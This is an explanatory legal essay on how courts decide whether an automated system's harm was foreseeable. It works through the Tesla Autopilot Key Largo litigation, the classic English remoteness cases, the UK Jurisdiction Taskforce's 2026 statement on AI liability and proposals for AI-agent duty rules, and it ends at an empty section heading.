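# How courts decide whether an automated system's behaviour was foreseeable to its operator

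## What foreseeability means in law and when a court asks about it

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle, killing one bystander and badly injuring another. The victims' side sued Tesla, and the court had to decide whether the company should have expected drivers to rely on Autopilot in that way.

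In law, harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected harm of that kind as a real possibility, even if it was unlikely. The test is objective, so a firm that never thought of a danger can still lose if a careful firm in its place would have. The answer depends a good deal on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm, since almost any accident looks unforeseeable when described in enough detail.

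Foreseeability is harder to judge with automated systems because no person chose the particular act that did the damage. Nobody at Tesla decided that McGee's car should run that stop sign. The parties therefore argue about earlier decisions on design, testing, release and supervision. Writing from a litigator's perspective, Och (2026) says in *Negligence & AI* that lawsuits over AI depend on how people selected, monitored and constrained a system, or failed to, and are seldom about AI in the abstract.

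### Actual and constructive knowledge

Actual knowledge is what the defendant in fact knew, which the plaintiff usually proves with emails, incident reports or testimony. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats the defendant as knowing because reasonable care would have revealed it. Suppose customers send a software firm forty complaints that its program places duplicate orders. If the engineers responsible read them, the firm has actual knowledge of the fault. If the complaints sit unopened in a support inbox, the firm may have only constructive knowledge, which is enough for most negligence claims. The complaints are also notice, meaning information that reached the defendant and should have alerted it to a danger.

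Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1881 that the law should excuse only people who "neither did nor could, with due care, have foreseen" that somebody would get hurt. Abungu (2026) quotes the line in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a law article on injuries caused by autonomous AI agents. Abungu treats it as part of a nineteenth-century shift toward foreseeability, before which English judges had cared mainly about whether the harm followed directly from the act.

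Foreseeability depends on the state of knowledge when the defendant acted, and courts warn jurors against hindsight. Tesla, for example, recalled vehicles over Autopilot's driver-attention controls in December 2023, more than four years after the Key Largo crash, and argued that the recall was inadmissible. Judge Beth Bloom settled what would go to trial in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). She found enough other evidence to let the plaintiffs seek punitive damages even if she ignored the recall.

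The difference between the two sorts of knowledge matters most when a plaintiff seeks punitive damages as well as compensation. Florida's statute allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Intentional misconduct means that the defendant actually knew the conduct was wrongful and injury was highly probable, but went ahead anyway. Gross negligence means conduct so reckless that it amounts to conscious disregard for the safety of others. In car cases, the Florida Supreme Court compares the required recklessness to manslaughter. Proof that the defendant should have known of a danger will often win compensation, but is not enough on its own for punitive damages.

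### Foreseeability at each stage of a negligence claim

Negligence is the ordinary claim for harm done through carelessness. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards them) and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that there was real damage. Causation includes both factual cause, which concerns whether the harm would have happened without the breach, and proximate cause, which concerns whether the link between them is close enough for the law to impose liability. Foreseeability can come up at three points in a negligence claim, and different people decide it.

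The judge decides duty first, as a question of law, so a defendant who persuades the judge that there was no duty never faces a jury. In *Ernest Quiroz Et Ux v. Alcoa Inc*, Justice Gould, writing for the Arizona Supreme Court, set out the traditional formula, under which a defendant owes a duty if he "realizes or should realize" that he is exposing a foreseeable plaintiff to unreasonable danger. Florida courts still reason in roughly this way. In their leading case, *McCain v. Florida Power Corporation*, a machine blade had hit a buried electric cable, and Justice Kogan (1992) held that a duty arises when conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk to others.

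States disagree about whether foreseeability should help decide if a defendant owed a duty of care. The disagreement goes back at least to *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), in which a railway guard knocked loose a package of fireworks and the explosion injured a woman some distance away. Judge Cardozo, for the majority, held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could reasonably have predicted harm to her. Judge Andrews, in dissent, thought that everyone owes a general duty of care and that a jury can weigh foreseeability as part of proximate cause.

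Abungu lists Arizona and Wisconsin among the states that have removed foreseeability from the duty stage, and New Mexico and Kentucky among those that did so later. The reasoning is that judges misuse it there by deciding questions of fact that belong to jurors. Most states have kept it, but they define it differently. Abungu reports a survey by the tort scholar Jonathan Cardi, who found the states split almost evenly between asking whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the plaintiff was, whether the risk was, and asking about foreseeability in general.

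Removing foreseeability from the duty analysis does not necessarily help plaintiffs. In *Quiroz* the Arizona court held that an employer owed the public no duty over asbestos that workers carried out of the workplace. Because the plaintiffs could not rely on foreseeability to establish a duty, they needed a special relationship or a public policy, and the court recognised neither.

The jury normally decides whether there was a breach, meaning a failure to take the care that the duty required. Jurors weigh how likely injury was from the point of view of a reasonable person in the defendant's position, how severe it might be, and what precautions the defendant could have taken. The required care increases with the foreseeable risk. The exact injury does not matter at this stage. Abungu borrows an example from Cardi in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home, and one hits a mailbox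 while the other kills two teenagers. Both were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers. Similarly, a firm that releases an untested trading program on a quiet day may be just as careless as one that does so on the day the market crashes, though only the second will pay substantial damages.

The jury also usually decides proximate cause, and at this stage the actual injury matters again. Jurors ask whether what happened was of the same general nature as the risk that made the conduct careless. They may also have to consider an intervening cause, which is a later act, often by another person, that may end the first party's liability. An act by a driver or safety operator is often an intervening cause. A foreseeable lapse by someone else does not automatically excuse the defendant, and an injury can have several proximate causes, none of which has to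 be the main one.

### Strict product liability

The Key Largo plaintiffs relied mainly on strict product liability and did not bring an ordinary negligence claim over Autopilot's design. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defective product without proof that it was careless. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida said that Florida law requires the plaintiff to show that the defendant manufactured a product, that the product was defective or unreasonably dangerous, and that the defect proximately caused an injury.

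In strict product liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness, but foreseeability still matters in the tests for a defect. Florida courts use two tests for a design defect, which is a flaw in the planned design rather than a fault in making one unit. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, including misuse that the manufacturer should expect and guard against. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the product's foreseeable risks, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.

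A product can also be defective because its warnings are inadequate. A manufacturer need not warn of an obvious danger, so the parties argue over what an ordinary person would have realised. Tesla said that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without watching the road. Judge Bloom instead asked whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious, and she left that to the jury.

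Foreseeability alone does not make a manufacturer liable. Florida courts repeatedly say that strict liability does not make a manufacturer an insurer against every foreseeable accident, since nearly any product can injure somebody if people misuse it badly enough. Abungu goes further and argues that foreseeability does not play the same structural role in product cases as in negligence. That seems right about duty, because a product plaintiff does not face the same threshold dispute over whether the injury was foreseeable. It is less convincing about evidence, because the plaintiffs' proof of a defect in the Tesla case was largely proof that drivers would predictably grow complacent, and a negligence plaintiff would have offered much the same proof.

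Software also makes it harder to distinguish design defects from manufacturing defects. The plaintiffs suggested that mistakes in developing AI might count as manufacturing defects, and asked the judge to leave the question open because the technology was so new. She declined because a manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design in a particular unit, and they had no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design.

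### Four kinds of claim

Automated systems also cause losses very different from those in a car crash, and these lead to claims in other areas of law. The table lists the question courts ask about knowledge in each area.

| What happened | Usual legal basis | Question about the defendant's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A car on driver assistance crashes | Negligence or strict product liability | Should the defendant have expected harm, or use, of this kind? |
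| A trading program makes a deal at an absurd price | Contract law on mistake | Did the people behind the program that gained know, or in some courts have reason to know, that the other side was mistaken? |
| Competitors' prices rise together through shared software | Competition law | Did the firm knowingly join an agreement or common plan on prices? |
| A company's chatbot gives a customer false information | Negligent misrepresentation, sometimes consumer law | Should the company have known that the statement was false, or taken more care to get it right? |

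Contract and competition courts ask about knowledge or agreement and seldom use the word foreseeability. A court deciding whether a trade stands asks what one side understood about the other's mistake, and a competition court asks whether firms acted together or each made its own choice. A finding in one field therefore does not carry over to another. For example, a finding that a trader did not actually know of a pricing error is little evidence of whether a careful exchange should have expected one.

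The cases are still worth comparing because judges and juries weigh the same kinds of evidence in them: what the program was built to do, what tests had shown, who had received warnings, what the logs recorded, and what people inside the firm wrote to one another at the time.

A claim can fail before the court considers what the defendant should have known. Negligent misrepresentation, for example, is a false statement made without reasonable care that causes a loss to someone who relies on it. Under Florida law, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant should have known the statement was false and that the plaintiff personally relied on it. The Key Largo victims were bystanders who had not relied on anything Tesla said, so Judge Bloom rejected the claim without deciding whether Tesla should have known that its statements about Autopilot were wrong.

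### Developer, deployer and individual user

"The people behind the system" may be several parties with quite different information. The developer builds the system or the model inside it. The deployer is the business that runs it in its own service or work. The individual user switches it on or acts on what it produces. The operator is whoever puts the system to use and can limit or stop it, and may be any of these three. In the Key Largo crash, McGee was the individual user, at the wheel with his foot on the accelerator. Tesla was the developer, and there was no separate deployer.

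In a hypothetical from Abungu, a hospital relies on an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and without approval of each step) to assign operating rooms, and the agent wrongly moves a critical cardiac patient down the list. The developer knows what its tests covered and may have seen similar ranking errors at other hospitals, but it probably does not know how this hospital's staff check the schedule. The hospital knows that, and it knows which patients cannot wait. A nurse who follows the schedule may see only a list that looks normal. If the patient dies, the death could be foreseeable to the developer as a type of error, to the hospital as a consequence of removing a manual check, and not to the nurse at all.

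Different defendants can owe different duties. According to Och, courts look at the relationship between the parties and how much control each defendant had. She says plaintiffs can sue everyone at the outset and use document disclosure to find out who controlled the risk, while defendants try to shift responsibility to others in the supply chain. She also warns that a company's own AI policies may become evidence of the care it should have taken, so a deployer that publishes ambitious safety promises may be held to a higher standard. More than one party can be liable for the same harm, as in the Florida case where the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility.

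### What each type of ruling establishes

News reports tend to say that a court "found" something when it made no such finding, so the procedural stage of a case matters to anyone citing it.

When a defendant files a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. If the judge denies the motion, the case continues, but the denial is not evidence that the defendant knew anything.

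Summary judgment is a ruling before trial that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide on a claim. By this point the parties have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses under oath, so a reader can learn much more about the facts from the ruling. The judge still does not weigh the evidence. She reads it in the light most favourable to the side resisting the motion and asks whether a reasonable jury could find for that side. A scrap of evidence is not enough. When Judge Bloom let the design-defect and failure-to-warn claims go to trial, she held only that a reasonable jury could find against Tesla. If a judge grants the motion, the claim is over, subject to appeal, but the reason may have nothing to do with foreseeability.

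Two Florida rulings from 2025 show how much the stage of a case can matter. In *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, a state appeals court refused to let a plaintiff add a claim for punitive damages. It held that the record did not support a finding that Tesla knew or reasonably should have known that its features were likely to cause death or great bodily harm. Four months later Judge Bloom sent the punitive claim in the Key Largo case to a jury. She pointed out that *Banner* was decided at the pleading stage on a thinner record, while she had evidence of what Tesla knew and what other carmakers had managed to do. That probably explains most of the difference, but perhaps not all of it, because the appeals court had also called Autopilot "state-of-the-art" and she did not accept that this ruled out punitive damages.

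In August 2025 the Key Largo jury awarded $243 million, $200 million of it punitive, according to the trade outlet CBT News. Jurors do not write reasons, so their findings have to be inferred from what the law required for each award. Compensation required a defect that helped to cause the crash. The punitive award required at least gross negligence, proved by clear and convincing evidence, so it is the closest the case came to a finding about Tesla's state of mind. The verdict resolved disputed facts between the parties but is not a precedent, and another jury could see the same evidence differently.

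The verdict is not necessarily final either. In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn it, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). By July the case was before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to punish.

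The plaintiffs sued McGee separately and he settled. A settlement ends a case without findings, so his establishes nothing in law about what he should have foreseen. Nor does it show how strong the claim was, since people settle weak claims to save costs as well as strong ones to avoid a verdict. Settlements also leave fewer findings on the public record. Fortune (2025) noted that suits over Tesla crashes often end in dismissal or settlement. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*, the company had yet to face a significant finding of liability in a litigated case when the Key Largo trial opened.

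Regulators' orders vary more. After a contested hearing, an agency makes findings that the firm had a chance to answer and can usually appeal. Many orders are settled instead. The agency publishes its account of the facts and the firm accepts a penalty, often without admitting or denying that account. A settled order is good evidence of what the agency concluded after reading the firm's documents, but no judge or jury has tested it, and it does not normally bind a court hearing a private claim. It can matter more to other firms, because once an agency has publicly described how a certain kind of system failed, a competitor running a similar one will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

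## How precisely the harm must have been foreseeable

A firm that wants to show a problem was unforeseeable has good reason to describe it in detail. In the Key Largo case, hardly anyone would have predicted that a driver would drop his phone just before a stop sign with a parked vehicle beyond it, but many people would have predicted that drivers who trust Autopilot sometimes stop watching the road. Both descriptions are accurate, and a court that adopts one of them has often already decided whether the crash was foreseeable.

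When software causes harm, engineers can often trace the failure to a chain of inputs that had never come together before, so the defendant can describe the harm narrowly and argue that it was unforeseeable. The plaintiff can answer that any program sometimes goes wrong. Common-law courts have settled on a rule between these two positions. The defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of harm, but need not have been able to foresee its extent or the exact way it came about.

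### The kind of harm

The modern rule comes from a case about a fire in Sydney Harbour. Furnace oil leaked from a ship, the *Wagon Mound*, and drifted to a wharf where workmen were welding. According to Quimbee, a publisher of case summaries, hot metal fell on something flammable in the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf and two ships under repair there.

The wharf's owner sued the company responsible for the ship, and the case reached the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia. The trial judge had found that the company did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that furnace oil would burn when spread on water. The wharf's owner had contributed to this finding by insisting that the spill must have been petrol, solely because it had caught fire. The oil had also clogged the slipways, which was minor, predictable damage.

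In the English case *In re Polemis* (1921), stevedores carelessly let a board fall into a ship's hold, a spark lit petrol vapour, and the ship burned out. Nobody could have anticipated the spark, but the court made the charterers pay for the whole ship because the fire followed directly from the carelessness. The Privy Council rejected that approach in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), where oil had fouled a wharf's slipways and later caught fire. Viscount Simonds held that the damage had to be "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen", and that fire was a different kind of damage from fouling. He pointed out that the older rule would let the wharf's owner recover for the fire because some oil had also fouled its slipways, while a neighbour who suffered only the fire would get nothing.

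The outcome then depended on what counts as a kind of harm, and in 1963 British judges gave two answers that are hard to reconcile.

*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a House of Lords case, arose from an accident in Edinburgh. Post Office workmen left an open manhole under a tent while they went for tea, with lighted paraffin lamps around it to warn traffic. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went in to explore. The younger one knocked a lamp into the hole, where the paraffin vaporised and exploded. Flames shot up thirty feet, and he fell in and was badly burned. The experts agreed that no one would have expected an explosion. The Scottish courts rejected his claim for that reason, although they accepted that a boy playing with a lamp might well burn himself.

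All five Law Lords disagreed with the lower courts. Lord Guest thought an explosion was simply one of the ways in which a paraffin lamp can burn somebody. It did not seem right to Lord Jenkins that, on the lower courts' distinction, the boy would have won if he had tipped the lamp over his clothes but lost if it had exploded in his face. Lord Reid said that the lamp was "a known source of danger" that had "behaved in an unpredictable way", and that this was no defence. His wording would be very useful to a lawyer suing over an AI system.

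Lord Reid still put a limit on liability. He discussed an earlier case in which a tea urn had scalded some children, and agreed that if the ceiling had fallen and upset the urn, the owners would not have been liable merely for failing to move the children away. The falling ceiling, rather than the owners' carelessness, would have caused the injuries.

The Court of Appeal decided *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* nine months later (in 1963, though many books give 1964, the year it was reported). A factory workman accidentally knocked a loose cover into a bath of molten sodium cyanide at 800 degrees Celsius. Nobody was alarmed, and two men moved closer to see where it had gone. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned the bystanders, including Doughty, who had come to deliver a message. Later experiments showed that the asbestos cement cover produced water when heated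 above 500 degrees, and the water turned to steam. Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for more than twenty years without anyone suspecting this.

Doughty's barrister argued that the case was like *Hughes*, because everyone knew that a falling object might splash hot liquid on people nearby, and the eruption was a more dramatic splash. The court rejected the comparison. Lord Pearce, who had sat in *Hughes* and called that accident "but a variant of the foreseeable", said it would be "quite unrealistic" to describe the eruption as a variant of splashing.

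Both claimants suffered burns, so the type of injury cannot explain the different outcomes. Part of the explanation is that everyone knew a lamp could start a fire, but nobody knew the cover could cause an eruption. The rest is which harms the missing precaution would have prevented. A watchman at the manhole would have protected the boy from both spilt paraffin and an explosion. At the factory, the known risk called only for care to avoid a splash, which would have travelled about a foot, and Lord Justice Diplock noted that no splash had touched Doughty.

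This suggests that a court should choose the description of the harm that would have led a careful person to take the precaution the defendant left out. Lord Pearce came close to saying so in *Hughes*, when he borrowed another judge's phrase and asked whether the accident was "within the risk created by the negligence". This approach still requires some judgment, but it gives a court a reason for its choice, which the words "variant" and "kind" alone do not.

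Harm of a foreseeable kind can still be very unlikely. The owners of the two ships damaged in Sydney brought their own claim, and in 1966 the Privy Council reached the opposite result about the same fire in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty (The Wagon Mound)*, usually known as *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*. On the findings in this second case, the ship's engineer ought to have known that the oil could catch fire on water, although the chance was small. Lord Reid said that a reasonable person would neglect a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The law requires people to act on "a real risk and not a mere possibility". Stopping the leak would have cost nothing, according to the law-notes site e-lawresources, and that probably decided the case.

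The two cases reached opposite conclusions about whether the same company could have foreseen the same fire because the parties had proved different things about an engineer's knowledge. The second case also weakens a defence that developers are likely to raise, that the error was rare. A firm that knows its program makes a dangerous error once in a hundred thousand runs cannot rely on that rarity alone if a simple limit in the software would prevent the error.

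### The UK legal statement of July 2026

None of those judges had to consider a machine that chooses its own next step. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, has tried to work out how existing law applies to one. Its final legal statement on liability for AI harms, published on 7 July 2026 after a public consultation, covers only harm that nobody set out to cause.

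The taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that this covers an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning, and a user's limited ability to control the output. Because unpredictability is part of the definition, accepting it as an excuse would excuse everyone who builds or uses anything the taskforce counts as AI.

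Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce as saying that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI causes by acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The taskforce adds that much will depend on what the system can and cannot do, how autonomous it is, and how closely somebody supervised it or should have.

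A system's capabilities determine which acts a careful firm should consider, since a program that can only reorder a list cannot send messages to patients. Supervision affects which mistakes somebody will catch before they do damage, so a firm that removes a human check should expect errors that used to be harmless to start hurting people. Pinsent Masons concludes that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable.

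Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) places the "highly likely" sentence in the discussion of causation, where the issue is whether the AI's own act breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. A claimant relying on negligence still has to prove a duty of care and a breach. The taskforce says that without fault, the person who suffers a loss generally bears it. The main exception is strict liability for defective products, which in Britain probably covers AI only when it is part of a physical product.

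The taskforce's wording also differs slightly from Viscount Simonds's older test, because it refers to the kind of act rather than the kind of damage. An AI agent might cause a familiar injury by doing something that nobody had thought of. The judges in *Hughes* would probably have found for the claimant in such a case, but a court that concentrated on the agent's act might not. Judges applying the phrase "of the kind in question" must also still choose how broadly to describe what happened.

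The taskforce is less inclined to hold developers liable when a person misuses their systems. It compares them to knife manufacturers, who know that criminals use knives but are not generally liable for stabbings. It considers a developer or deployer unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the firm could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the firm to be liable.

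Developers of general-purpose models also get some protection when there is no bad actor. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks foundation model developers, whose general models other businesses build on, are unlikely to owe a duty over unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. Such a model has so many possible uses that a claimant may struggle to show a particular one was foreseeable. By contrast, the developer of a narrow tool for reading medical scans may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to spot, and harmful.

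That is a sensible starting point, but it should not protect a firm that sells its general model to hospitals and knows how they use it. A&O Shearman also doubts the knife comparison, because misusing an AI model could do far more serious and widespread harm than misusing a knife.

The statement seems least certain about the systems for which "highly likely" would matter most. A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce conceded judges may struggle to hold providers liable for the most autonomous systems unless tort law develops. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, who was a member of the expert group that supported the drafting, also lists highly autonomous systems among the hardest areas.

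The statement is not legally binding. Matthew Lavy KC, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the team had deliberately avoided saying what the law should be. Still, English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* points out. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that the new one will be persuasive too, which is probably right because there are so few decided cases.

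### Should the law relax the test for AI?

Some American scholars think that AI's unpredictability threatens the whole foreseeability test. Yavar Bathaee has asked how the law can expect a reasonable person to foresee what a model will do if the people who built it cannot. Abungu replies that this unpredictability results from developers' own choices. The argument relies on abstraction, the computer science practice of specifying a component by its inputs and outputs and leaving everything else out. An engineer who defines a coffee machine as something that turns water and beans into coffee has decided not to think about where the water comes from. Similarly, developers choose huge neural networks over simpler models that people can interpret, because the networks perform better, and they choose to give an agent a goal rather than a fixed list of steps. Abungu argues that they should therefore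 not be able to use the resulting opacity as a defence.

Abungu's proposal is narrower than the argument. It covers only personal injury claims against developers of agents that can carry out multi-step tasks or write and run their own code. It changes only the duty stage, where judges would treat as foreseeable any personal injury resulting from an agent's "misuse, misalignment, or malfunction". Misalignment means that the system acts against what people intended.

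The effect would vary by state. Oregon courts already more or less presume foreseeability when they decide duty, so nothing would change there. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless policy reasons displace it, and Abungu would allow only extraordinary reasons, such as national security. New York judges look closely at the facts of each case, so developers there could lose the most. Abungu mentions that Kentucky moved away from this approach because its judges had been granting summary judgment to defendants too readily.

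According to Abungu, Maarten Herbosch and Gabriel Weil also favour broad categories of harm. Herbosch holds that negligence can still apply if a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm, and he wants targeted refinements to the law rather than an overhaul. Weil wants courts to interpret foreseeability broadly when they decide proximate cause, so that a developer is liable if it could have anticipated the general risk. He accepts that the outcome is much less certain in cases of complicated alignment failures and malicious misuse.

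A category such as "malfunction" is too broad, because it is hard to think of an injury by an AI agent that nobody could call misuse, misalignment or malfunction. The trial judge in *Doughty* relied on a similarly broad category. He said it was common knowledge that some substances explode in extreme heat, so the factory should have taken every possible precaution to keep them out of the bath. Lord Justice Diplock answered that the firm could then use the furnace only at its peril, since the furnace's whole purpose was to have things put in it. He called this strict liability, and Lord Justice Harman said it made the employer an insurer of the worker's safety.

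Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating argue that liability for unforeseeable harm is unlikely to make anyone more careful, because people cannot guard against what they cannot foresee. Abungu answers that foreseeability would still matter at the breach and proximate cause stages, and that easier access to court might push developers towards more transparent designs.

The answer about the later stages is a good one, because a developer that owes a duty can still show that it tested the agent properly, or that nobody could have expected that kind of injury. It loses the chance to end the case early, which means more legal fees and pressure to settle, but this is far from strict liability. The *Doughty* objection is stronger against Weil's approach, because proximate cause is the last point at which foreseeability can limit a claim. If the general risk at that stage is defined only as the agent going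 wrong, any careless developer is liable for whatever follows.

The argument about design choices is less convincing as an account of foresight. It does answer a developer that knew it could not predict its agent and then claims to be surprised. But a developer can be responsible for a system's unpredictability without being able to foresee a particular kind of injury. The factory in *Doughty* chose its furnace and its cover, and the Court of Appeal did not treat those choices as knowledge that an eruption could happen. There may also be no transparent alternative that works. The decision trees and rule-based systems Abungu suggests could not do much of what people want from an agent, and choosing the only workable design is not obviously careless. The proposal can survive these objections, since a fair case for a broad duty test can rest on keeping factual disputes for juries.

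But it would not help with most losses outside personal injury. Someone who loses money through a trading program or a chatbot's wrong answer would have to rely on existing law.

### One scheduling error, described three ways

In the hospital example, suppose the patient with a critical heart condition dies waiting after the scheduling agent moves them down the operating list. Investigators find that the laboratory had changed the format of its results that evening, so the agent read the patient's blood test as missing and ranked the patient as stable.

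| Description of the harm | Foreseeable to the developer and hospital? | What remains to argue about |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may make a mistake that harms a patient | Yes, with any such agent | Whether they took reasonable care |
| The agent may rank an urgent patient too low, and staff may not notice in time | Probably, depending on the tests, earlier errors and checks on the list | What each of them knew, and what they did about it |
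| A change in laboratory format may make the agent misread this patient's test on this night | Almost certainly not | Nothing, because the claim fails |

The middle description fits *Hughes* best. A ranking error is the known danger of a ranking system, and the changed format is only how this one happened. The missing precaution leads to the same description, because a doctor who reviewed every downgrade of an urgent patient would have caught this error whether the cause was a data format, a bug or a badly worded instruction. The review is also cheap, so under *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* the hospital could not excuse omitting it merely by showing that serious ranking errors were rare.

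A different accident would help the defendants more. Suppose the agent ranked everyone correctly but sent so many queries that it slowed the hospital's network, and a heart monitor on another ward failed to sound its alarm. Reviewing the list would not have saved that patient, because the list was correct. The developer's lawyers could fairly cite *Doughty* if nobody had reason to suspect that the agent could affect the monitors, but not if an earlier trial had slowed the network.

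The description a court uses may also depend on where the family sues. Abungu expects that, in a state with a fact-specific duty test, the developer would argue that the demotion came from an unforeseen interaction between its planning algorithms and the hospital's data, and might win before trial. Under the proposed category, the judge would ask only whether an agent had injured someone through misuse, misalignment or malfunction, and a jury would then consider something like the middle description.

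In England the family might not need to win that argument, because an NHS trust owes its patients a duty it cannot delegate. A&O Shearman reports the taskforce's view that a trust could be liable for a fault in a third party's diagnostic tool even if the trust had taken all reasonable steps. The same reasoning probably applies to a scheduling agent. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer, and the two would argue about what the developer should have foreseen.

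## Prior warnings and usage data: what Tesla was shown to know about Autopilot

The plaintiffs in the Key Largo case described the harm at a middle level of detail, much like the ranking error in the hospital example. They argued that Tesla should have expected some drivers to trust Autopilot too much, stop watching the road and crash somewhere the system could not handle. They then had to show that Tesla knew of this danger before 25 April 2019. For punitive damages, Florida law also required them to show at least a conscious disregard for other people's safety.

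Most of the plaintiffs' evidence appears in Judge Bloom's order of 26 June 2025, which dealt mainly with Tesla's requests to grant summary judgment and to exclude their two main experts. The experts were Alan Moore, a crash reconstruction engineer, and Mary Cummings, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems. When the judge accepted evidence at this stage, she meant only that a jury could reasonably rely on it.

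### The crash on Card Sound Road

McGee was a few miles from home, at night, on a poorly lit two-lane rural road where people walk and drivers often stop at the side. He made the 100-mile trip from Boca Raton two or three times a week. Autopilot was steering the car and controlling its speed, which Tesla's software limited to 45 miles per hour on roads like this one. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62.

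About a minute before the crash, the display showed a message that the cruise control would not brake while McGee pressed the accelerator. He then dropped his phone and reached for it as the car approached a T-junction. The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car gave no audible warning and did not brake. It hit the side of the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was badly hurt.

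The two sides disagreed about how much of Autopilot was still working. Tesla said McGee had switched off automatic braking by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs pointed out that Autopilot stays on until the pedal is pressed past 20%, which he never did. Judge Bloom left the question to the jury.

### The safety board's recommendation

In 2016 Josh Brown died in a crash while driving a Tesla with Autopilot on. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates crashes but does not regulate carmakers, examined the crash and sent recommendations to six manufacturers, including Tesla, which did not respond. In recommendation H-17-41, the NTSB asked the manufacturers to limit each driver-assistance system to the conditions they had designed it for. It also asked for better ways to detect whether a driver was paying attention, and concluded that force on the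 steering wheel, which Tesla measured for this purpose, was a "poor surrogate" for attention.

The recommendation was the plaintiffs' best evidence of actual notice, because a public body had written to Tesla about the danger and suggested a remedy. Judge Bloom relied on it when she admitted both experts' opinions on where Autopilot should have been available, and she listed it first among her reasons for letting the jury consider punitive damages. She dated it to 2016, when the investigation began, but the plaintiffs' brief dated it to 2017, which fits the recommendation's number. Both dates are well before the Key Largo crash.

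Tesla answered that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which, unlike the Board, regulates vehicles, had rejected the Board's recommendations. But the letter it cited dates from June 2020, so Tesla could not have relied on it in April 2019. The letter may still suggest that informed people disagreed about whether the restriction was necessary, which would help Tesla more on recklessness than on foreseeability. NHTSA later criticised Autopilot's weak controls, and its findings led to the 2023 recall. Because of their timing, those findings are better evidence that the danger was real than that Tesla knew of it in 2019.

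Judge Bloom then barred the plaintiffs from using the recommendation at trial. A federal statute forbids the use of any part of an NTSB report in a suit for damages "resulting from a matter mentioned in the report". She had already excluded the Board's report on Brown's crash under this statute, and she extended the ban to safety recommendations. She gave her fullest reasons in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Reconsideration* (2025), issued six days into the trial.

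The plaintiffs argued that the statute bars a report only in cases about the accident it covers, so they could use a report on Brown's crash in a case about McGee's. The judge replied that the statute's word "matter" could just as easily mean the suspected design defect. She also reasoned that Congress wanted the Board to speak freely about safety, and that people would have a reason to lobby it over the wording of its reports if they could use them in court. She excluded even the factual parts of Board reports. The jury could see only the separate factual reports that individual NTSB investigators write.

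The plaintiffs most needed the recommendation to prove that Tesla had received a warning, whether or not the Board was right. Courts often admit a document for that limited purpose even when it can't be used to prove that its contents are true. This statute forbids any use, so the ruling is probably correct, but the result is odd. Judge Bloom had sent punitive damages to the jury partly because Tesla ignored a warning, and she then had to keep that warning from the jury.

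The ban applies only to the NTSB. According to Midpage, a legal research site that summarises rulings, NHTSA reports remained admissible. The ban would not stop a plaintiff suing over trading software or a chatbot from using another regulator's warning letter, though the ordinary rules of evidence would still apply.

### Tesla's manual, logs and survey

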